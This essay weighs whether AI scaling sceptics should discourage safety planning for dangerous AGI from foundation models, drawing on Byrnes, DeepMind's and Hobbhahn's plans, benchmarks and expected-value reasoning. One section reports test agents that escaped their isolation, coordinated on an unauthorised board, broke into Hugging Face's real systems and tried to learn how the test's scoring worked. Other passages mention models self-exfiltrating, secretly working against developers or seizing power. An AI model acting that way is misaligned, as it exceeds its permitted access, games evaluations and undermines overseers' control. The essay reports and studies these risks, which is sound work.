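# Should researchers discourage contingency planning for dangerous AGI from scaled-up foundation models?

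## What is the disagreement about?

Most research on the safety of advanced AI now deals with foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. The best known are the large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots and coding assistants. Many safety researchers expect developers to keep improving these models until one can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and they are preparing for the dangers of such a system. Some of their colleagues doubt that foundation models will get that far, because they expect AI that powerful to need a different kind of algorithm, which nobody has found yet. These doubters can either leave everyone else's preparations alone or try to talk people out of them.

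Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety and now works at the Astera Institute, doubts that scaled-up foundation models will become dangerous AGI but does not discourage others from preparing for it. In a June 2025 essay on how superintelligence might arrive with almost no warning, he wrote that LLMs would not scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", even with images and sound, further training on problems with checkable answers, or better surrounding software. He called this his belief and said he would not argue for it there. He added in brackets that he could be wrong and did not "want to discourage people from contingency-planning" for the possibility.

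He had held much the same view since 2022, when he began a fifteen-part introduction to the safety of what he calls brain-like AGI, which works by the same principles as the human brain. In the current text, last revised in June 2026, he sorts future AGI into brain-like systems, systems like today's deep neural networks, and everything else. He thinks the brain-like kind has a probability well over 50%, and he does little work on the other two. But he considers all three likely enough to plan for, and he is glad that other people are planning for the ones he doesn't work on. He suggests that the exact odds hardly matter to anyone who agrees that all three need planning. That seems right for deciding whether to prepare at all, but the odds seem to matter much more for deciding how many people should work on each.

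A comment of April 2023 brought in a different worry. Byrnes had just published a post describing himself as an "LLM plateau-ist", and a reader asked how far GPT-4, then a month old, had surprised him. Byrnes replied that he had become less sure of one thing. LLMs might fall well short of the most powerful possible AI and still be powerful enough to "launch a successful coup against humanity". He had not really considered this until the month before. He did not expect it to happen, but he was not confident enough to go around arguing against people who were preparing for it. (In June 2026 he added a note regretting the word "plateau". Chess engines get stronger with every version and will never take over the world, and LLMs might likewise keep improving at some things while staying bad at others that matter more.)

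In 2024, on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said again that he did not oppose such planning, since he had been wrong before. But this time he complained that safety researchers make confident guesses, based on current LLMs, about how much computing power the first AGI will need, which companies will build it and what it will be good at. He thought such guesses were fine if they were conditional on scaled-up foundation models leading to AGI. In his experience, though, researchers tend to drop that condition and treat the contingency plan as a forecast.

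Byrnes gives two somewhat different reasons for not discouraging this planning. In the introduction, he says the scenario is likely enough to deserve a plan. In the later remarks, he thinks it very unlikely but does not trust his judgement enough to want others to stake their work on it. He gives little argument for either reason, and two of the later remarks are bracketed asides.

### The terms

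Byrnes uses "LLM" loosely to mean foundation models in general, including any later training, tools and surrounding software. Developers no longer rely on text prediction alone, so a sceptic who doubted only that would not be doubting current systems. *Scaling* means improving these models mainly through more computation, more data and more of the known kinds of training, without a new kind of learning algorithm. A *scaling sceptic* thinks scaling is unlikely to produce AGI.

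Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can carry out whole ambitious projects without human help. Byrnes's usual example is an AI that writes a business plan, founds the company and builds it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue. *Superintelligence*, which is further off, means AI that is far better than people at working things out in essentially every field.

Other researchers set a lower bar for AGI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, considers a system that equals the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) considers an AI that could replace a top researcher at an AI company. A system might meet either standard and still need a person to keep a business on course for ten years. So two people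 who expect much the same systems can disagree about whether LLMs "will become AGI".

For safety, how much harm a system could do matters more than whether it counts as AGI. The *scaling scenario* therefore includes both the case where scaled-up foundation models become AGI and the case where they fall short of it but are still dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Byrnes worried about the second case in 2023. In the *new-paradigm scenario*, dangerous AGI comes from a substantially different kind of algorithm. *Contingency planning* is work that people do now to prepare for an outcome that may not happen.

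### Worried and unworried sceptics

Byrnes doubts that LLMs will lead to AGI, but he is still very worried about AI. He expects brain-like AGI to arrive eventually, probably in 5 to 25 years, and without some conceptual breakthrough he expects it to be ruthless and indifferent to whether people live. He wrote in 2023 that he would be slightly *less* worried if he thought LLMs were enough. He also expects at most about two years between the new kind of AI looking irrelevant and its becoming superintelligent, so safety researchers would have to prepare while it was still obscure. In his view, work on LLMs draws on the same small pool of people and money as work on a danger he considers both likelier and worse, which gives him as strong a motive as any sceptic to discourage it.

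In a 2024 comment, Byrnes replied to a different kind of sceptic, a forum member who had argued that if the AI researcher François Chollet was right about the limits of LLMs, then AI safety was probably not among the best ways of doing good. Byrnes described a world where everyone has reason to think that a formidable alien species will reach Earth one day, though nobody knows when. A scientist sees dots in the sky and announces that they are the alien ships, but they turn out to be meteors. Byrnes said that the case for preparing is still as strong as it was before the scientist's mistake.

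The other man did not accept that anyone knew the aliens were coming. He said that, having looked through the telescope and found meteors, he would be very upset to see effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their time and money) still raising funds for an anti-alien laser instead of buying bednets against malaria. He called himself deeply uncertain whether AGI was far away, and doubted that probabilities meant much here. Byrnes pointed out that Chollet himself expected AGI between 2038 and 2048, so someone can doubt LLMs without expecting AGI to be far away.

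Byrnes and his critic therefore face different questions about discouragement. Byrnes has to ask whether LLM safety researchers would do more good in another part of AI safety, while his critic has to ask whether they should work in AI safety at all. If the critic concluded that they shouldn't, his conclusion would also apply to Byrnes's own research.

### What the planning consists of

DeepMind's strategy is an example of this planning, and a large part of it is testing models for dangerous capabilities. Staff first work out how someone could use a model to do severe harm, for instance through a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They then write tasks that serve as proxies for the abilities required and see how well the model does. They translate the level of ability at which misuse could occur into a threshold score. If the model scores below it, they can argue that the model lacks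 the ability to do the harm and needs no special safeguards. They also forecast when a later model will reach the threshold, to estimate how long they have to prepare the safeguards.

A second strand is alignment training, which aims to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Ordinary training relies on someone telling good output from bad, which gets difficult once the model knows more than the person judging it. Shah and colleagues want to use the models to help with the judging. In one arrangement, two copies of a model each point out flaws in the other's output to a human judge, so that the judge can spot subtle errors they would otherwise miss and mark down the copy that made them. Even a model trained on good judgements may still misbehave in unfamiliar cases, so researchers also search for inputs that cause misbehaviour and add them to its training.

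Interpretability research tries to work out the computations inside a trained model. If it succeeded, researchers could check whether a model that passes all its tests only appears well-behaved, and whether its stated reasons for an answer are its real ones. In April 2025 the DeepMind team judged the field too young for either check and asked for more basic science.

All of this preparation is for one kind of AI, as the team acknowledges. It assumes that the current paradigm will remain "the dominant approach to increasing AI capability for the foreseeable future". This is partly a forecast, looking mainly at the years to 2030. The team thinks the present approach is the most plausible route to highly capable AI because it has a strong record, faces no obviously insurmountable barrier and has no mature rival. The assumption also has a practical purpose, since designing safeguards requires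 some picture of what they must guard against. The team thinks it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030, so it wants safeguards that a developer could apply at short notice to models as people build them now.

Shah and colleagues also discuss two ways the assumption could fail. If progress slowed to a crawl, much of the research would lose its relevance, but much of the danger would also go away, and they describe this as failing "relatively gracefully". A new paradigm would be more serious, because many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to rethink the approach from the bottom up. Byrnes expects roughly this second case.

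DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm covers many kinds of learning and search, though, including the combination of trial-and-error learning (reinforcement learning) and look-ahead search that mastered the board game Go. When asked in the comments on his introduction what makes an algorithm brain-like, Byrnes mainly named a form of reinforcement learning in which the system learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. Some systems he would count as new might therefore fit DeepMind's definition, and the two sides disagree more about LLMs than about the current paradigm.

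Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research wrote his plan in January 2025 for a narrower and more urgent case. It is his advice to an imagined AI company that says it will have AGI by 2027, will do whatever he advises, and will accept a delay of no more than three months. He assumes no new paradigm, so the AGI is a transformer, the network design underneath today's LLMs, with software around it, a great deal of reinforcement learning and perhaps a better memory. He also assumes no breakthrough in safety research and no major new treaties or laws.

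Hobbhahn sets two minimum requirements. The first is that nobody can steal the model and it cannot copy itself out. The second is that the first AI to greatly speed up research is not secretly working against its developers, because he hopes to use that AI to do a century's worth of safety research in under a year. His list of priorities then starts with keeping models reasoning in plain language that people can read, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary use. He also wants companies to test models for bad tendencies as well as dangerous abilities, and to study how a model comes to deceive its developers. Better near-term alignment training and more openness about safety plans rank lower. Interpretability also ranks lower, because with two or three years to go, he considers it too risky a bet to work out the fundamentals first. He compares the plan to a car that has brakes but no seatbelts,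 and invites readers to produce a better one. One reader answered that the plan left governments out, and proposed briefing senior officials and preparing them for emergencies.

These dates are Hobbhahn's median forecast, but he does not ask the reader to share it. He says that people with longer timelines should still consider his plausible, with a probability of more than 10%, for example, and so "there should be a plan". A sceptic could argue that the probability is much lower, or that a probability of that size does not justify this much work.

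"Contingency planning" is the sceptic's term for preparing for dangerous AGI from scaled-up foundation models. The DeepMind team treats this work as the main plan and recommends longer-term research bets, such as applying formal methods to AI, as a supplement. Byrnes would more or less reverse this emphasis.

### How much of the field does it

Byrnes estimated in 2025, from impression and without a count, that "probably >95%" of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. In support, he named the large AI companies and several well-known policy and funding organisations. He also reported scrolling past twenty posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, before finding one that neither concerned today's LLMs nor assumed they were on a path to superintelligence.

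The 95% figure doesn't separate what people work on from what they believe. Byrnes concedes that many of the researchers he counts would readily agree, if asked, that AI might change in important ways before superintelligence. He includes them because everything else they say seems to assume that it won't. In 2023 he had noticed people who claimed to put at least half their probability on routes other than LLMs and their close relatives, but who acted as if they put none there. His charitable explanation was that they worked on the LLM case because it was more urgent and easier to make progress on. If that is right, a fair number of the 95% are already doing contingency planning in the sense he approves of. His estimate may then be roughly accurate about the field's work but well off about its beliefs.

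### What a sceptic can do about it

The mildest thing is to work on something else. Byrnes studies brain-like AGI and leaves LLMs to others, and this asks nothing of anyone.

He also argues that the field should divide its effort differently and do serious work on the next paradigm now, while that paradigm still looks like a curiosity. Someone can accept that LLM safety work is valuable and still argue that the next researcher would do more good elsewhere. People who expect AGI from LLMs have similar arguments among themselves. For example, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) discusses how to weigh effort for an early AGI against effort for a late one.

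Criticising particular projects is also different from opposing preparation, since the objection is to the project's design or likely effects. Byrnes makes many criticisms of this kind. He doubts that LLMs will ever be more than a handy research tool, and if he is right, safety research can't be handed over to them. In 2023 he thought that a pause in training very large models would probably backfire if AGI was going to come from a different approach, because it would push researchers towards new algorithms. People who think scaled-up foundation models could become AGI also criticise projects. Hobbhahn, for example, ranks fundamental interpretability low, and nobody takes him to be against preparing.

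Discouraging the whole category would mean telling people that preparing for dangerous LLM-based AI is not worth doing, whoever does it and however well. A sceptic might say this to students choosing a field, or urge funders to stop paying for the work. Byrnes has declined to do this, although he does everything else described here. The distinction is not always clear in practice, since a student who is told that too many people already work on LLMs may take it as advice not to. Byrnes's critic in the 2024 exchange came closer to discouraging the whole category with his complaint about the laser and the bednets, but he was arguing about what effective altruists should put first and did not say that nobody should work on AI safety.

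## How likely is it that scaling produces dangerous AI?

People who argue about whether LLMs "will get there" tend to conflate four possibilities. Scaling alone might produce AGI. Scaling might fall short but need only a modest addition, such as a way for models to remember what they learn on the job. Models that never become AGI might still cause a catastrophe. Or such models might do the research that leads to the next paradigm.

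The sceptics' reasons mostly concern scaling alone, so someone can accept all of them and still be unsure about the other possibilities. Byrnes was in this position in April 2023, when he stopped being sure that weaker models couldn't manage a coup. The possibilities also overlap, so their probabilities can't just be added. For example, models might do serious damage one year and, with a better memory, become AGI the next.

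### Why sceptics expect LLMs to fall short

Byrnes claims that LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text. In the main stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in text that people have written. This makes it competent very quickly, because people have already worked out and written down most of what it needs. But Byrnes thinks it also sets a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, and that it's unclear how to get a model much beyond that. Deaf children in Nicaragua grew up without any grammatical language and invented one, but he doesn't think an LLM trained without any grammatical language would start producing it.

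But developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, reinforcing whatever led to the right answers. A reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay asked why this couldn't take models past human knowledge, since proof-checking software, the economy and nature can all reward a solution that nobody had found before. Byrnes had dismissed such training in the essay without argument. In 2023 he could fairly say that LLMs had succeeded because developers gave up on reinforcement learning, apart from an optional last step. That description is now out of date, which weakens this part of his case.

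He also keeps some of his reasons private. He thinks that if he is right about what LLMs lack, publishing it could help someone build AGI sooner. Withholding these reasons is consistent with his other views, but it prevents other people from evaluating them.

Another reason for doubt is that LLMs stop learning when their training ends. A model's knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In ordinary use these stay fixed, even when the model reads new material in its context window, the text it is currently processing. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that a model can't acquire the ability to keep learning by copying people who have it. People's brains change as they learn, and a model with fixed weights would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes without making any of them.

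Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. A developer trains an LLM on data with all linear algebra removed, puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context window, and asks it hard questions that go beyond the books. Byrnes predicts that the LLM would fail. An LLM produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, passing the text through a fixed number of layers for each one. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, and Byrnes thinks the subject has more of these steps than a single pass allows. The model could write notes to itself, but Byrnes thinks it would understand them no better than the textbooks. A human student would also find the books unintelligible at first, but could read them after some weeks of study.

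One commenter replied that the notes could be much better than a textbook. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try another explanation when one didn't work. This would be messy and inefficient, but so was the human invention of linear algebra. They added that automating AI research might not require learning anything so deep, because training already covers the relevant fields. Another commenter had long argued that models would need to change their weights, but said that this view had made his predictions worse. He now leaned towards betting that occasional retraining on a model's own output would be enough.

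If he is right, LLMs need a modest addition, not a new paradigm. Byrnes doubts that anyone can turn an LLM into a real continual learner. But he says readers should not conclude from the essay that LLMs can't scale to superintelligence. The essay makes a narrower point about imitation.

Byrnes bases his broadest argument on the human cortex, which consists of roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers. He believes that it runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how it works. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple algorithm that can reach AGI and that researchers haven't discovered yet, and he guesses that it could train to human level on something like one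 gaming graphics card.

This is a good reason to think another route to AGI exists, but a much weaker reason to think LLMs can't get there too. Byrnes himself noted in 2023 that there might be several routes, in which case what matters is which comes first. A reader who had worked on brain modelling thought the cortex was doing roughly what LLMs do, and that LLMs mainly lacked an equivalent of the regions beneath it. That reader expected AGI to be "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM".

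### What other researchers think

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is a more outspoken sceptic. In early 2025, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", as Fortune (2025) reported. He still held this view in September 2026, when the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He objects to LLMs in particular, and thinks the first AGI may well use another form of deep learning.

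Many academics seem to share his doubt. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for a study of the field's future (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Among those who answered the question on AGI, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the study's panel of 24 experienced researchers saw weaknesses in current systems that included poor long-term planning, no continual learning and no structured memory of past events.

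The 76% is a share of respondents, not a probability. A respondent who gave scaling a 30% chance would presumably have ticked "unlikely", so most of the sceptics could still take the possibility quite seriously. The question covered all current AI approaches, not just LLMs, which makes the doubt broader. But it asked only about scaling them up, so someone who expected AGI from an LLM with a new kind of memory could also have answered "unlikely".

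The AGI result may also come from a self-selected group, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on and only a little over half chose reasoning. Of those who did, about 62% thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit logic and rules. People with that view were already likely to doubt LLMs. The study also finished in spring 2025, before most of the results below.

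### The measured record

LLMs have improved a great deal since 2023, which is consistent with Byrnes's view. In his June 2026 note regretting the word "plateau", he extended the comparison with chess engines by imagining an exam that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. Each new engine would be stronger at chess than the last but would still score 50%.

This correction makes his position clearer but harder to test, because a sceptic can dismiss any test that LLMs pass as no more significant than chess. The position is testable only if sceptics say in advance which tests would count. Byrnes has partly done this with the billion-dollar company and the linear algebra experiment.

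The most obvious measure of progress is the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks therefore can't show how fast models are improving now.

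The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that a stricter version of this measure, which requires success 80% of the time, was doubling about every four months. Going from sixteen hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, so models would reach year-long tasks in a little over two years if the trend held. Even then, somebody else would have defined those tasks, while the founder of a company has to keep working out what to do next and live with earlier mistakes. One commenter argued that people's chance of success keeps rising the longer they work at something, because they learn, while a model's levels off. If so, the trend in task length could overstate how well models would do over several years.

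ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing whether a system can learn something new. It puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of these environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released the test in March 2026, when the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software around the model), which is the score to compare with the earlier ones. It scored 99.9% with a different harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the context window.

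The difference between Astra's two scores suggests that better software around the same model can supply some of what the model seems to lack. This is evidence that scaling needs only modest additions. But each environment is a small, closed world with a goal to discover, and a system can do well in all of them without being able to run a project for years. The foundation says it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

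AI has improved even faster at mathematics. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch later corrected errors in the set and cut this tier from 50 problems to 43. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. However, mathematicians chose the problems, and each has a definite answer.

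On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it has not released, many of them with proofs that software can check. It warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If even a modest share of the new results hold up, existing human knowledge does not much limit what AI can do in mathematics. Byrnes could reply that proofs are unusually easy to check. He has also said that mathematicians seem to agree that LLMs, despite their achievements, haven't been coming up with useful new concepts. Specialists will need time to judge whether these manuscripts contain any.

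Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for Astra, and since September 2024 it has grown by about 14 points a year. The index shows that progress hasn't slowed, but no score on it corresponds to AGI, and it can't reflect abilities that none of its benchmarks test. An index made only of chess puzzles, for example, would keep rising even if AI made no progress at trivia, a gap that Byrnes's mixed exam of chess and trivia would reveal.

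Anyone who expected LLMs to stop improving was wrong. People can still believe that LLMs will never manage years of independent work, since none of these measures tests that. But the list of things LLMs can't do has shrunk quickly, which is a reason to be less sure about the remaining items.

### Danger without AGI

The clearest evidence on what weaker systems can do comes from an accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the main aim seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging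 Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

None of this required AGI. Hacking has clear, checkable results, so current training methods are well suited to teaching it. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they still cooperated in large numbers for something as trivial as a test score. Researchers who worry about models short of AGI had warned about both of these things and can now point to a real case.

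Breaking into computer systems is still far from causing a catastrophe. To take over a country, a group of AI systems would have to hold power for months or years while people tried to stop them. That may require abilities that sceptics think LLMs will never have. In May 2026, one reader of Scott Alexander's blog, *Astral Codex Ten*, argued that an AI that needed people to teach it new tasks could automate 90% of intellectual work and still be unable to take over the world. Another reader thought a system with weaknesses in only 1% of tasks could probably still improve itself. People could also supply the abilities the models lack. For example, a government or a criminal group could do the long-term planning and leave the hacking to the models.

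Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced systems that learn by imitating people would probably not cause human extinction. They rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some subroutine inside the imitator. Their conclusion is somewhat reassuring about models that only imitate, but it doesn't obviously apply to today's systems, which developers also train by trial and error to succeed at tasks. It also doesn't cover catastrophes short of extinction.

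So Byrnes was right in 2023 to separate this possibility from AGI. The Hugging Face breach should make a sceptic less confident that models short of AGI are harmless, though it is much weaker evidence about whether they could cause a catastrophe on their own.

### If LLMs do need a successor

Many people who doubt that LLMs will become AGI conclude that AGI must be far away. Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that this doesn't follow. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years before he wrote, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine more years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so he expects an advance as important as that in about sixteen.

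He thinks the advance is as likely as not by those dates. He gives a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years, and of one as big as deep learning within five. A simple version of the law reproduces these figures. If a paradigm has lasted *t* years, the chance that nothing comparable appears in the next *s* years is *t*/(*t* + *s*). The chance of a comparable advance is therefore 25% when *s* is a third of *t*, and 50% when *s* equals *t*. The formula gives about a 53% chance of another advance like the transformer within ten years, and about 38% for one like deep learning.

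This is a very rough way to forecast. It uses one date for each paradigm and ignores how hard the missing problem is. The next big advance also might not be the last one AGI needs. Alexander recognises that the easiest discoveries may already have been made, but he thinks the growing number of researchers makes up for this, and that AI will soon be helping them. He also expects a new paradigm to spread fast. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because companies had to scale up, and now they already have the computing power.

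A reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay took the opposite view, arguing that the success of LLMs was the only reason anyone expected AGI soon. If LLMs fizzled, the reader saw no reason to expect something better within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its algorithm. Another commenter replied that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime now costs only around $200,000 and might cost $30,000 in five years, which would let many more researchers experiment at that scale. But the commenter thought that, without LLMs, such reasons justified at most about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years, well below what Alexander's rule suggests.

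Alexander also argues that a new paradigm might barely disrupt the trend. Companies have little reason to risk trying anything else while extra computation keeps improving LLMs. If it stopped doing so, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried existing alternatives, after which progress would resume from the same point. Byrnes expects a much sharper break from the trend. On either account, doubt about LLMs is a poor reason to stop worrying about AGI. But Alexander's argument doesn't make the dangerous system more likely to be an LLM, and whether work on LLMs would help with their successor is a separate question.

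LLMs might also find that successor themselves. Byrnes, who expects them to remain handy tools, disagrees. He adds that he isn't sure he would care, since he worries most about the world after the discovery, whoever makes it. In another exchange, a reader told him that nobody could yet know how far LLMs would get. The reader had seen no convincing argument against the possibility that a much larger model would be clunky and unsuitable for many purposes, but still just good enough to develop a better kind of AI within a year or two. Someone who doubts that LLMs will become AGI could easily accept this, and it would make LLM safety important even if the most dangerous system wasn't an LLM.

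### The range of credences

A commenter on Alexander's essay complained that people who worry about AGI switch between calling it unlikely but worth acting on and calling it overwhelmingly likely. Another replied that these are often different people who give different probabilities. The people who have thought hardest about LLMs also disagree about the probability.

LeCun sees almost no chance of AGI from LLMs. Byrnes gives it "pretty low weight", without a number. He ruled it out in 2025, but in the exchange about larger models he said he was less confident than LeCun and added, "who knows, I guess. Shrug." In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel attributed businesses' limited use of AI to abilities that models still lacked, but he expected AGI within "the next decade or two".

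In a June 2025 reply to Byrnes's essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that LLMs will have more or less scaled up to it, or at least to the full automation of AI research. This estimate covers further reinforcement learning as well as scaling. He said he hadn't thought it through very carefully, but found it hard to imagine moving above 90% or below 30%. He guessed about 30% for superintelligence from scaled-up LLMs. He gave about 3% to a version of Byrnes's scenario in which a small team with little computing power goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks.

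The 65% estimate assumes that AGI arrives before 2035. Someone who accepted it and gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then would put the chance of AGI from LLMs by that date at about a third. A reader suggested 2030 or 2032 as a better cut-off, because by then growth in computing power will have to slow and easily available training data will be running out. The reader thought that if LLMs haven't automated AI research by that time, everyone should become much more confident that it takes a new paradigm.

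These estimates all concern AGI, superintelligence or automated research, so they don't cover catastrophes caused by weaker models, which the scaling scenario also includes.

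## Does the cost of being wrong justify preparing for a scenario one doubts?

People insure their houses against fires they don't expect, because a fire would cost them far more than the premium. The usual argument for preparing for the scaling scenario is similar. It doesn't depend on the scenario being likely, so even a scaling sceptic could accept it.

### The expected-value argument

A sceptic can prepare or not, and the scenario can happen or not, which gives four outcomes.

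| | The scaling scenario happens | The scaling scenario does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The work costs money and effort, and disaster is less likely | The work costs money and effort, and some or all of it goes to waste |
| Do not prepare | Disaster is more likely | Nothing is lost |

If dangerous AGI never arrives, people who prepared for it will have lost money and some years of research. That loss is much smaller than the one they risk by not preparing, since dangerous AGI could kill them and everyone else.

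How much this inequality justifies depends on the probabilities. Let *p* be the sceptic's credence in the scenario and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that if the scenario happens and nobody has prepared, the chance of disaster is *r*. The expected loss without preparation is then *p* × *r* × *L*. Preparation costs *c* and lowers the chance of disaster by *d*, so the expected loss with it is *p* × (*r* − *d*) × *L*, plus the cost *c*. The second total is smaller when

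*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The chance of disaster without preparation, *r*, has dropped out. Two people who disagree about how dangerous the models would be can therefore still agree on preparing if they agree on how much good it would do. But *d* can't be larger than *r*, so someone who sees almost no danger must also think that preparation would achieve almost nothing.

A sceptic might give the scenario a 5% chance and think that, if it happened, preparation would lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people now alive, preparation would save 0.05 × 0.01 × 8 billion lives, or 4 million on average. At a cost of $10 billion, that would be $2,500 per life. This estimate leaves out future generations, whom many people in the field would also count.

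The result depends on *d* exactly as much as on *p*, though sceptics and their opponents argue mostly about *p*. If preparation were a hundred times less effective, it would save 40,000 lives on average, at $250,000 each, and the critic who wanted to buy bednets would have a strong case.

One reason may be that *d* is harder to estimate. Benchmark scores and expert surveys give at least indirect evidence about *p*. To measure *d*, someone would have to compare a world that prepared with one that didn't, and only one of them will exist. Breaking *d* into steps helps a little. Preparation averts a disaster only if the research produces something that works, the developer of the dangerous model uses it, and it then prevents a disaster that would otherwise have happened. If the chances of these steps were 20%, 25% and 20%, *d* would be 1%. Those numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones.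 If the chance that the developer uses the research were 5% instead of 25%, the 4 million lives would fall to 800,000.

Disagreement about *d* can be deeper than disagreement about timing. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a philosopher argued that AI risk deserves urgent attention if there is even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive. An AI researcher replied that the chance was well below 1%, but that safety work would be a poor choice even at 1%, because nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. This second claim implies that *d* is close to zero. The objection is stronger against planning for an undiscovered algorithm than against planning for the scaling scenario, where researchers can already experiment on predecessors of the system they fear. The researcher did not accept that argument either, and considered most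 current safety research an unimportant sidetrack.

Another participant guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was one in ten million. Eliminating that risk would save, on average, 800 of the people now alive, compared with 4 million in the example above. People who accept the same formula can therefore get answers that differ by a factor of thousands. This participant favoured some investigation but did not think more was urgent.

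### Is this Pascal's wager?

The most familiar objection is that the argument works like Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they think God's existence unlikely, because an eternity in heaven outweighs anything they could give up on earth. The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* explains one flaw in this reasoning. Many religions promise eternal bliss to their own believers and punishment to everyone else, and a god might even reward atheists for their scepticism, so the possibility of infinite rewards supports conflicting choices.

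The sceptic's 5% differs in two ways. The possible loss is enormous but finite, so preparing for it would not be worthwhile if the probability were low enough or the preparation took too many resources. And one in twenty is an ordinary risk, of the kind people take seriously when they buy insurance or decide whether to have an operation.

In *Beware Pascal's Scams*, Nick Szabo makes an objection that applies even when the rewards are finite. On a naive calculation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1 billion justifies spending up to nearly $1 million worth of effort. Szabo objects that outside a lottery, such a low probability usually comes from poor information, not from a count of similar cases. The true chance could be a thousand times lower, and the calculation would seem just as sound.

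A credence of 5% in the scaling scenario is less vulnerable to this, because the decision would probably be the same at 2% or 10%. But preparation only helps if the scenario happens and the preparation makes the difference. In the example, the chance of both is 5% of 1%, or one in 2,000. That is smaller than the chance in Szabo's example, and it depends on a guess about *d* that has even less support than the guess about *p*. The benefit of preparing may therefore be a Pascalian long shot even though the scenario itself is not.

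Byrnes thinks people often make the opposite mistake. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a computational physicist described a conference of about 250 people in their field where LLMs came up only in two jokes. The physicist doubted that AI would replace scientists any time soon, and wrote that there was still "no guarantee" that the recent rapid progress wouldn't stall. Byrnes called this "the insane bizarro-world reversal of Pascal's wager", in which people refuse to prepare for a risk because there is a slight chance that it *won't* happen. He compared it to leaving a space heater next to the curtains because there's no guarantee that the house will burn down.

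Byrnes was talking about AGI of any kind within 30 years. He thought nobody could reasonably be 95% confident that it wouldn't arrive by then, and he suggested 50% as a more sensible figure. His reply works well against someone who accepts such odds and still does nothing, but not against a scaling sceptic, who thinks there is a large chance that the scenario won't happen.

At 5%, neither comparison fits, so one has to estimate the costs and benefits. Byrnes has given a rough threshold, although he was arguing in the other direction. He wanted researchers who expect AGI from LLMs to think about the new-paradigm scenario too, because many of them give it more than a 10% chance, which he considered high enough to be worth their time. Hobbhahn used the same figure to argue for planning around short timelines. If a 10% chance is enough for LLM researchers to consider Byrnes's scenario, it should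 also be enough for sceptics to accept planning for AGI from LLMs. But Byrnes himself may give the scaling scenario less than 10%, and spending billions on a scenario requires a higher probability than thinking about it does.

### What if nobody knows the odds?

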